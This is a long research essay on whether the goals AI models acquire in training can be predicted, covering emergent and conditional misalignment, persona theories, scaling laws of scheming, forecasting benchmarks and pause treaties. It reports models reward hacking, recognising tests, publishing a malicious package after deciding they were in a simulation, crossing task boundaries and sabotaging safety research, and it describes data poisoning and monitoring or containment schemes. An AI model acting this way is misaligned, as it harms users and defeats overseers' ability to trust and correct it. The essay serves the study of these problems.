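The leading explanation for these results is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2026. To predict text by millions of writers, a pretrained model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people. Later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. If a training example changes how the model represents the Assistant, the Assistant should behave differently wherever it appears.

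Evans explains emergent misalignment in this way, partly in terms of prior probability. We can make the idea precise with Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a helpful assistant slips an undisclosed security hole into its code 1% of the time, a malicious one does so 50% of the time, and after pretraining the malicious character is 10,000 times less probable than the helpful one. Each insecure example multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 0.5/0.01 = 50. Those odds are 1 to 4 after two examples and 12.5 to 1 after three.

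A third character, who is kind and honest about everything except code, explains the examples just as well as the malicious one. But hardly anyone in the pretraining text is like that, so this character starts out much less probable. If it starts out a thousand times less probable than the malicious character, it will stay a thousand times less probable however many insecure examples follow.

The same calculation explains the control experiment. A helpful assistant will also supply insecure code if a user asks for it for a class, so the examples are not evidence of malice. Inoculation prompts would work for the same reason. The calculation also suggests that making bad characters rarer in pretraining won't help much, because a malicious character that starts out ten times rarer needs less than one extra example to catch up. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found results that agree with this.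 Changing the pretraining data made models behave better at first, but all four models still became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

These numbers are invented, however, and gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Nobody can yet measure how probable a given character is in a real model. So far, researchers have mostly used the persona model to explain results they already had.

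It has also made at least one successful prediction. Evans's team reasoned that data without any bad behaviour could still cause misalignment if it pointed to a bad character. They fine-tuned a model on about 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, points out that the data would have passed a thorough safety audit.

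Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. In their experiments, models prompted to play an evil character were about as evil on prompts far from the training data as on prompts close to it, while fine-tuned models were worse on prompts close to it. This counts against a complete change of character, but Evans doesn't claim one. Evans thinks the helpful character breaks down into a mixture, so the same model answers the same question sometimes well and sometimes badly.

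### What heavy reinforcement learning does to the character

Evans's team also mixed bad data with good. Most of the training examples were ordinary recipes, but any recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The resulting model generally behaved normally. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The good recipes had only confined the bad character to conversations about the sea, where few testers would look for it. The team calls this conditional misalignment. Qureshi reports that corrective training and innocent explanations in the prompt could hide misalignment in the same way, so inoculation may be less effective than its scores on standard tests suggest.

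*RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning does something similar to frontier models. Suppose some coding environments reward cheating. Training on them teaches a model both that cheating is fine in general and that it is fine in tasks like these. Other environments contradict the first lesson and largely cancel it, but nothing contradicts the second. The model ends up with one character for ordinary conversation and another for very hard coding tasks, and the two can differ in beliefs as well as behaviour.

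The post applies this to an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious software package on the real internet during a security test. The model had written that this would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that certify secure connections. If training always rewarded hacking and never rewarded deciding "this is real, so I should stop", it would have favoured finding reasons to think that everything is simulated.

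Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that relying on a good character from pretraining has the same weakness. Under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives, a model can learn to adjust its apparently aligned thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that proponents of the persona model also leave open whether heavy reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character. Networks can learn to play games at a superhuman level starting from random weights, without any human text to imitate. The more of a model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the less reason there is to expect a character learned from human text to persist.

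An Anthropic report from August 2026, cited in a reader's comment on the post, fits the split account rather well. Researchers trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real cheats, and the model became strongly reward-seeking but not broadly misaligned. If cheating had turned the Assistant into a generally bad character, it should have behaved badly everywhere.

But the result also fits the simpler theory that the model has a single disposition to please whatever grader it imagines. *RL creates split personas* doesn't choose between the two theories. In favour of splits, it points out that developers could train a model to answer in one word whenever a prompt contains "banana", and the model would hardly need to imagine a grader who likes that. Splits don't readily explain, though, why models write more about graders as reinforcement learning continues. The reader who cited the Opus 4.8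 result, and who has worked on measuring reward-seeking, wasn't sure what the persona model would have predicted beforehand.

Anthropic had reported that its most recent model stopped hacking once it realised that its surroundings were real. The post suggests that this may be because the model had less reinforcement learning, and predicts that more of it, in environments that allow cheating, would teach the model to conclude that it is in a simulation. Others can test this prediction. If the model still stopped hacking in real surroundings after such training, that would be evidence against the split account.

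### Good behaviour spreads too

If a little bad data can spoil a model's general conduct, a little good data might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They had a language model write conversations that each tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of twelve domains. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating every robot's software for a cosmetic gain and offers a small, reversible trial.

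They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the new conversations made up 5% of the training, with rewards for showing the traits. A third model trained on 5% health conversations alone. The researchers compared the models on tests that other people had mostly designed for other purposes:

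| Beneficial training | Tests | Better than the standard model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 tests of safety, honesty and health | 44 | 9.1 points |
| All domains | The 16 of those 53 built from real user traffic | 14 | 3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | 17 | 11.3 points |

With training in all domains, the model did significantly better on 30 of the 53 tests and significantly worse on 3. Training only on conversations about health raised the model's score for not cheating from 13.6% to 40% on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

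To check other explanations, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The improvements disappeared, so they came from the reward rather than the topics. The trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats against 1.5%. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It was also no worse at mathematics, science or programming. The gain on real user traffic was much smaller, which could mean that part of the improvement depends on the model recognising a test.

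They also fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model trained without reinforcement learning. The comparison model had also missed the standard training, so any long course of reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

The researchers write that the spread from health to other subjects was "initially surprising to us" and partly inspired the study. By the time they ran the full comparison, they had a hypothesis about its direction, and the results supported it. They predicted better than the experts did with insecure code, but their hypothesis did not predict the 9.1 points or which three tests would get worse.

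For the adviser, this is the most encouraging evidence so far. It suggests that rewarding honesty about medical questions could make the adviser more honest about business plans, even if its training includes none. Evans expected good behaviour to spread in this way, but stresses that almost any kind of misalignment is harmful, while developers want one particular kind of good behaviour with extreme reliability. If a billion people use a model, a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations will affect a great many of them.

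### One boundary kept, others crossed

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how unevenly trained behaviour can carry over outside a benchmark. OpenAI had taught its models not to manipulate people into giving them access (social engineering). According to Pachocki, the agents never did this during the incident. But they took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

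Pachocki attributes this to how such training works. Developers reward good conduct in the situations they think of, which works well on average but depends on how many situations they cover and how the model extends the lesson to the rest. Pachocki doesn't explain why this boundary carried over. It may be more concrete than "stay within your task", or OpenAI may have trained it in settings more like the incident. Either explanation would help forecasters predict whether the next boundary will carry over.

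The incident is consistent with the results on beneficial traits, because a model can score well on average and still cross some boundaries. Suppose a model respects each of 20 boundaries with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It would score 95% on average but respect all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models (about 0.11 on average), so good conduct on one test is weak evidence of good conduct on another. A useful forecast would therefore have to cover each boundary separately.

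### From small models to large ones

All this concerns the same model in new situations. Scaling also changes the model, and the insecure-code experiment shows that results from a small model can be misleading. Weaker models from OpenAI and other developers showed much less misalignment after the same training. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in the earlier GPT-4o. A developer who took the precaution of trying the dataset on a small model first might have concluded that it was fairly safe.

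Evans suspects a weak model doesn't understand what makes the behaviour bad. It would have to notice the security hole, realise the user hadn't asked for it, and see that the user might come to harm. Weaker models do become misaligned when the bad behaviour is easier to recognise, as with harmful medical advice. But Evans says the effect of a model's strength is still not well understood, partly because something like malice is hard to quantify. Weak models also couldn't attempt to sabotage a real codebase competently enough for anyone to measure it.

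In January 2026 Apollo Research proposed looking for scaling laws of scheming, which would do for covert misbehaviour what existing laws do for loss. Its proposal rests on a claim about why scheming might grow. Developers can reward only what looks good to them, not what is good, and Apollo expects three pressures to result:

- Long, difficult tasks reward gathering resources and bending rules, and the benefit grows with the length of the task.
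- Imperfect oversight penalises the misbehaviour it catches, so the misbehaviour that remains is the kind it misses.
- A model may behave well only because it has worked out what its overseers want to see. Rewarding its good behaviour then also strengthens that kind of reasoning.

Apollo is betting that reinforcement learning on long tasks produces these pressures whatever the design of the network, so researchers could study them in today's models and extrapolate. Apollo has begun with the third pressure, which it considers the least understood, and hopes to extend the results from models that game their overseers to models that do so to pursue a hidden goal.

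One of its toy examples concerns size. Larger models understand their overseers better, so gaming them pays off in more training environments, and each success makes the model likelier to try it in others. Some invented numbers show why this could be hard to see coming. Suppose that an environment where gaming pays raises the model's tendency to game by 0.20 per round, and one where it doesn't pay lowers the tendency by 0.05. If gaming pays in a fraction f of the environments, the average change is

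0.20 × f − 0.05 × (1 − f)

which is zero when f = 0.2. Now let f double with each generation of models, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%. In the first two generations training reduces gaming, in the third it has no effect, and in the fourth gaming grows quickly. Someone who plotted only the amount of gaming would have two reassuring results before the trend reversed. Someone who had measured f could have predicted the reversal from the same two models. This is a good argument for Apollo's plan to study the causes of scheming and not just its frequency, though it assumes that researchers can find and measure the real equivalent of f.

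A scaling law for behaviour could fail to predict larger models because developers also change their training methods. They repair environments that allow cheating, add training on beneficial traits and change their graders, and any of these might matter more than size. Apollo replies that if the mechanism behind a law is robust, such details can alter when a problem emerges but not whether it does. Even if this is right, it doesn't help much with a decision to resume scaling, which depends on whether the problem will appear in the next model or three models later. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 and its apparent absence in Olmo 3 also suggest that the details can matter a great deal.

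Apollo says researchers can't yet tell whether the scheming seen in experiments will persist in future systems. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that "our large-scale training runs are experiments", whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

No developer appears to have published a numerical forecast of an alignment property before a frontier training run and then checked it against the finished model. The closest forecasts either concern smaller models or later stages of training, such as the predicted changes in Olmo's values and the rankings of Li and colleagues, or predict only the direction of an effect. The second group includes the hypothesis that more varied training favours reward-seeking and the split-personas prediction about Anthropic's model, though the latter does concern a frontier system and was posted before anyone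 had seen the result.

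## How long such a science might take

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he doesn't expect a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Few people are better placed to make this judgement, but he doesn't list the missing steps. His view also fits the plans of OpenAI, which wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment.

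If he is right, developers need more powerful AI to develop the theory, but they aren't allowed to train it until they have the theory. A pause on those terms would never end unless people could develop the theory without AI's help, today's models were already powerful enough, or the pause allowed a limited increase in capability for this purpose. A limited increase would be risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, observes in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* that an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to an AI that can improve itself.

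Pachocki wants developers to build safety cases step by step with the help of automated research, and to slow down when they lack confidence in those cases. He doesn't propose making a predictive science of goal formation a condition for resuming scaling.

### Is the theory possible at all?

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of time would be enough, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does that some programs have and others don't, such as never praising a ruinous business plan. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

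Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why with an imaginary troublemaker. Suppose someone had a checker, V, that could read any program and always tell whether it was aligned. The troublemaker could then write an adviser that contains a copy of V and works like this:

1. It runs V on its own code.
2. If V's answer is "aligned", it praises the ruinous plan.
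3. If V's answer is "misaligned", it gives honest advice.

V is wrong about this adviser in either case, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

The proof needs only one program that makes the checker fail, so it doesn't show how many ordinary programs would. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program but still allows results about particular programs. Similarly, mathematicians prove individual statements all the time, even though no procedure can decide every mathematical statement.

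For many networks, a computer could in principle answer the question. If a network always finishes its calculation and its input is L bits long, someone could try all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues note that running the network in a loop, as an agent, removes the guarantee that it will finish, but a limit on the number of steps restores it. Trying every input would take far too long, though, because a prompt of 125 characters has about 1,000 bits, which allows some 10³⁰¹ different inputs. Testing already faces this problem, and a theory is supposed to make such a search unnecessary. The requirement is also for a forecast with a margin of error, and a forecaster who is right 99% of the time doesn't contradict Rice's theorem.

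The strongest impossibility argument concerns goals that change as models grow. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "is still safe after the change". Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't avoid this limit, because any supervisor capable enough for the job is also subject to it. He also shows that any limited testing scheme that never rejects correct evidence will approve some sequence of systems that are unsafe throughout.

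These results prove that such sequences exist but don't show that ordinary training produces them. Developers choose their training plans, so they need a forecast only for the plan they intend to use. The theorem is more worrying for a model that freely redesigns its own successors, because its developers would no longer be choosing the changes. It is also a reason to make a new forecast at each step, since a certificate for one model doesn't automatically cover the next.

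### Regularities that survive messy details

A more practical doubt is that small details of training can change the outcome. In experiments, the outcome has depended on the length of the answers, one sentence in a prompt, or chance in the first few samples. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. If their measurement errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. If training is like this, even someone with the full training plan might be unable to tell which of two goals a model will acquire.

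People can predict that January in Moscow will be colder than July, even though they can't forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training has large-scale regularities too. The paper points out that researchers know the rule for every update and can record every weight. The obstacle is complexity, but physicists have often found simple laws for complicated systems.

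One of their examples concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The best rate normally falls as networks get wider, so a developer can't simply find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Theorists solved this by writing the rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and working out the right exponent c for the different parts of a network. The η₀ that works best in a narrow network is then close to the best in a wide one. If c is −1, for instance, a part of the network that is ten times wider needs a tenth of the rate. Durand and Lesley had a matching rule of this kind for propellers. Nobody has one for goals, but it is encouraging that one exists for any property of training. The mathematics behind it strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and theorists are still working out why it succeeds so well in real ones.

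In another example, researchers trained image generators with different designs on the same kind of data, then started them from the same random noise. The generators produced nearly identical images. If goals behaved like this, a forecaster could ignore much of a network's design. Ye and colleagues found that most of their datasets changed five other models in the same way as the first, which suggests that some dispositions do behave like this.

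Simon and colleagues say their theory would describe average behaviour, not the worst case, and would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. Whether an AI adviser wants approval is such a question, so they would need to combine their theory with work on interpreting networks. They expect major progress on ten open problems "in the coming years", but don't say how many. Their evidence makes a theory of training look attainable, but it is much less relevant to a theory of goals.

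### What researchers could learn during a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers improve their methods by testing them on models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. As evidence, she cited the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and, in her view, produced theories that did little good and spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

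Belrose was largely right about what researchers would have lost from a pause in 2023. The insecure-code effect was strong in GPT-4o and much weaker in less capable models. The evidence that metagaming and reward-seeking can grow during training came from o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Researchers limited to GPT-4 would probably have missed both.

A pause that began now would give researchers far more to study than one that began in 2023. Belrose found it hard to imagine that year how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and if that was right, there was little left to learn from it. Today's models exploit flaws in how they are graded, recognise tests and overstep the limits set for them, often for reasons nobody can explain. Much of the recent work on these problems used models that anyone can download. Cloud, Soubki and colleagues, and the team of Sun, Conmy and Engels all used models with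 at most 8 billion weights. The models that Redwood Research taught to cheat are much larger, but their weights are also public.

Other experiments needed a company's help. Only OpenAI had the o3 checkpoints, and only Anthropic had the training environments in which its model learned to cheat and then to sabotage. But neither experiment required a model more capable than any before it. For this kind of work, access to existing models matters more than scaling, and companies could grant that access during a pause.

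A pause would, however, prevent researchers from checking whether a forecast holds for a model more capable than any yet trained. They could still test forecasts on smaller models, writing down each forecast before moving to a larger size. Going from half a billion weights to a trillion is a 2,000-fold increase, enough for three tenfold steps. These tests would show how often forecasts hold as size increases, but not whether they would hold for abilities that no model has had.

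A reader of Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* uses the Wright brothers to argue for learning by building. The brothers learned to steer an aircraft by building better and better gliders, and collected their own data on wings when the published figures proved unreliable. This supports Belrose, since the gliders had to fly fairly well before anyone could learn to control them. But the Wrights got many of their figures by testing small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, which is closer to what researchers could do in a pause.

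Belrose also warns that chips could keep improving during a pause that doesn't cover hardware. If their performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. The first training run after a long pause could then be a much larger jump than any the theory had been tested on, and the longer the science takes, the larger the jump its forecasts may have to cover.

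### A science that makes AI more capable

Soares worries that the science could help someone build a dangerous AI before anyone knew how to give it good goals. He expects that anyone who understood a model in detail would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Tidying up the mess would make the model easier to direct, but it would also make the model reason faster and more reliably. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

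There is some evidence for this. Cai and colleagues found a simple pattern in how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and used it to speed up training. The rule for learning rates makes large models cheaper to develop, and Simon and colleagues hope a mature theory will make training faster still. But some parts of the science carry less of this risk, and researchers could work on them first. A measure of reward-seeking, or a warning that a dataset will make a model dishonest, does little to make a model smarter.

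Belrose and Pachocki agree with Soares that progress in alignment and capability is hard to separate. Pachocki gives the example of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing. Belrose concludes that a pause on capability would also hold back alignment, while Soares sees the link as a reason to stop altogether.

During a pause, limits on computing power would keep most people from immediately using a discovery about how to make AI more capable. But each such discovery would reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, making the pause harder to enforce. This makes it difficult to decide what research to publish. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published a plan for the US and China to slow AI development together. *Total research transparency would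 be nice* describes the plan's main mechanism as an agreement by the two countries to let each other see all AI research. This should help the science, because more people could check and build on each result. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objects that someone might publish a learning method efficient enough to need only modest hardware, and wants penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that these restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and the safety cases for it.

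### What AI could do, and who could check it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Today's AI may therefore already be powerful enough to help with the mathematical part of a theory of goals.

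Because a computer checked every step, nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof. A mistaken or deceptive step would have failed the check. Such a check covers only the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by it. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on its meaning. Only some of the work on a theory of goals is like this:

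| Work an AI might do | How people could check it | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about how traits spread | Check the proof in Lean | Real training may not meet the theorem's assumptions |
| Forecast the result of a small training run | Do the run and compare | The method may fail for larger models |
| Forecast the goals of a model beyond today's frontier | Train the model, which the pause forbids | The forecast itself, until scaling resumes |
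| Argue that some measurement captures a model's goals | Weigh the argument and try other measurements | A persuasive mistake may convince everyone |

An AI could prove in Lean that a certain rule for updating a model makes the approval goal more common. The proof wouldn't show whether a real adviser's training follows that rule, or whether the number used to represent the approval goal measures it. There is also no agreed formal statement of "this model wants to help its users" to prove.

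A misaligned assistant would do the most damage in work that people can't check. It would be helping to write the theory people use to judge its successors, and perhaps itself. An assistant that seeks approval would tend to produce theories that reviewers like. A scheming one would have reason to leave out anything that would expose its goals. This is plausible because Anthropic's cheating model sometimes tried to sabotage safety research.

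Some invented numbers show how much checking matters. Suppose an AI proposes 200 theories, of which two are sound. Reviewers accept a sound theory 90% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time. On average they accept 1.8 sound theories and 9.9 flawed ones, so about 15% of the accepted theories are sound. If the AI has learned to write what reviewers find convincing, and they accept 20% of flawed theories instead, that share falls to about 4%. Lean, a computer proof checker, accepts almost no flawed proofs, however persuasive their author is.

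Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of the AI Futures Project's plan, discusses this problem in *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the US and China would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and set those AIs to work on alignment. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch them. These measures mostly guard against escape, and an AI can write a misleading theory without escaping. The plan's first research task is therefore to make the AIs trustworthy enough that they won't fake their alignment work. In the best case, they would then replace today's networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about, which would move much of the work into the top row of the table.

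According to the technical notes summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, AIs may be comparatively bad at conceptual research whose results are hard to verify. The notes add that smarter AIs might not speed up the research, because people would have to hold it back until they understood it well enough to know it was correct. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agrees that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophy to hand such problems to them.

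### What the timescales rest on

The best-known date comes from the AI Futures Project's plan, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that development would take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

Alexander's account makes clear that the decade isn't an estimate of how long the science will take. He gives these reasons for not going more slowly:

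- Treaties break down. The main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.
- Each country might hide some of its chips. The authors think inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, until a dangerous model needs so little hardware that nobody can find it.
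- The world faces other dangers that AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

These limits determine how much time is left for alignment. Alexander writes that the AIs would have about ten years to solve it, but by his own dates they would have closer to five, from the mid-2030s to 2040. He also thinks that if trustworthy AIs then wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

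In a conversation reported in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, expects limits on training to last three or four years at most. Antra calls doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream", because anyone who broke the rules could gain enormously. Antra argues that a secret AI is useful straight away, whereas a secret weapon is of little use until its owner reveals it. The argument is informal, and no calculation supports the figure. The technical notes for the AI Futures Project's plan consider a shorter period, in which a single careful company has a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals. They describe takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result in that case.

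Other people want much longer. A contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario prefers a delay of more than 25 years, or limits on the supply of chips, which might give 15 to 30 years by themselves. Another commenter suspects we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set no date in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without the risks they fear.

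None of these figures is based on estimates of how long each remaining problem might take. History doesn't narrow the range much, since engineers used steam engines for more than a century before they had thermodynamics, while Fermi's reactor ran four years after the discovery of fission. Reliable forecasts for small, familiar training runs seem possible within a few years, because researchers already have candidate measurements and can repeat such runs cheaply, but any date for a theory that would hold beyond today's frontier is a guess.

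Even so, a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the science would take people 30 years without AI, and that 70% of the work is of a kind they can check automatically. If AI does that part a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total is

30 × 0.3 + (30 × 0.7) / 100 ≈ 9.2 years

which would just fit into a ten-year pause. If only half of the work allows such checking, the total rises to about 15 years. An AI that was a thousand times faster, instead of a hundred, would save only about ten weeks in the first case. On these assumptions, more powerful AI would do little to shorten the wait unless it also helped people find ways to check the other 30%.

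## How a theory could be used to decide whether to resume

Someone will have to decide when the science is good enough to resume scaling, and past treaties offer little help. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none sets out conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their exit provisions mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

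### What existing proposals ask for

Some people have begun to write such conditions for AI. Tens of thousands have signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft treaty a month later. Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, announced a bill in September 2026, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman proposed in November that AI companies agree on limits that would loosen over time.

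| Proposal | What it would stop | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | A "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly a "years-long track record" of solving alignment problems and an "established consensus" that the methods work |
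| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Sanders and Casar | Other advanced AI development | A new federal agency with "clear rules and model review processes" |
| OpenAI | Progress past each agreed level of capability | "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" |

None of these proposals requires a theory of goal formation. The draft treaty comes closest, because it is partly a response to the lack of predictive science. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the finished model's abilities, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the same institute, proposes a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophic risk, but largely leaves open how development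 would then restart.

A scientific consensus could form around a theory or around several years of good test results. The Statement doesn't specify which evidence should persuade scientists. A theory by itself also wouldn't secure public buy-in. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that 64% agreed with the statement in the organisers' polling and 5% supported the status quo.

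Under the Sanders-Casar bill, even a perfect theory would not lift the ban on superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, so developers who resumed scaling might soon build systems that are banned. The pause on other advanced AI is temporary. Afterwards, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The new agency could make forecasts of a model's goals part of its review, but the bill's summary doesn't require this. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

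Altman and Brockman's "safeguards" could consist entirely of containment and monitoring, which a company can do without being able to predict anything about its next model's goals. OpenAI had already promised in 2025 to halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. When it decided in August 2026 that Astra had reached that level, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They would measure capability by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text and gives no information about what it pursues.

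The same newsletter quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wants "a vastly better science of the nature and development of AI behavior". Thomas lists this, along with outside audits and better methods of control, as something people could do if AI development were slower, not as a condition for speeding up again.

### Registering forecasts before training

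Finke compares several kinds of condition for relaxing a limit on AI. A fixed deadline is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research is a much better guide, but countries would find it harder to agree that enough progress had occurred. A public record of forecasts could make that judgement easier. It might work like this:

1. Before a training run, the developer gives its complete plan to several rival teams of forecasters. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, developers would already have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10²² operations.
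2. A neutral body gives the teams a list of questions about how the finished model will behave. Many of the questions concern situations unlike anything in the training. The developer doesn't see the list, so it can't adjust the run to make particular forecasts come true.
3. Each team deposits its answers as probabilities before the training starts.
4. The neutral body tests the finished model and scores every team against a simple baseline, such as the assumption that recent trends will continue.

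Some of the runs should include a change that would break the trend from earlier runs if a team's theory were correct. Otherwise a team could predict the results well just by extrapolating that trend.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a team gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

the average of (p − y)²

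Lower is better, and a team that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a large test of this kind for fine-tuning, with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct. A typical question is whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make it noticeably more sycophantic. They developed their forecasting method on the 12 weaker models and scored it on the five strongest, using datasets they had held out during development.

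Misconduct increased in about 22% of the test cases. Answering "22%" every time would give an error score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17. Chen and colleagues' best method scored 0.134, about a fifth lower. In this method, an AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misconduct. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common that kind of misconduct usually is and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning. Leading language models did much worse when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time on a balanced set of questions, where guessing would get 50%.

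This shows that people can already score forecasts of misconduct, and that some methods beat a sensible baseline. A test of maturity would have to be harder. The outcomes already existed when the forecasters made their predictions, so nobody registered a forecast before training. All the training was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers measured misconduct with multiple-choice questions. When they used their forecasts to remove harmful examples from a dataset, models trained on the filtered data usually answered those questions better, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was within the margin of error. A regulator should therefore score forecasts on what models do in realistic tasks.

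### Telling a theory from a curve fit

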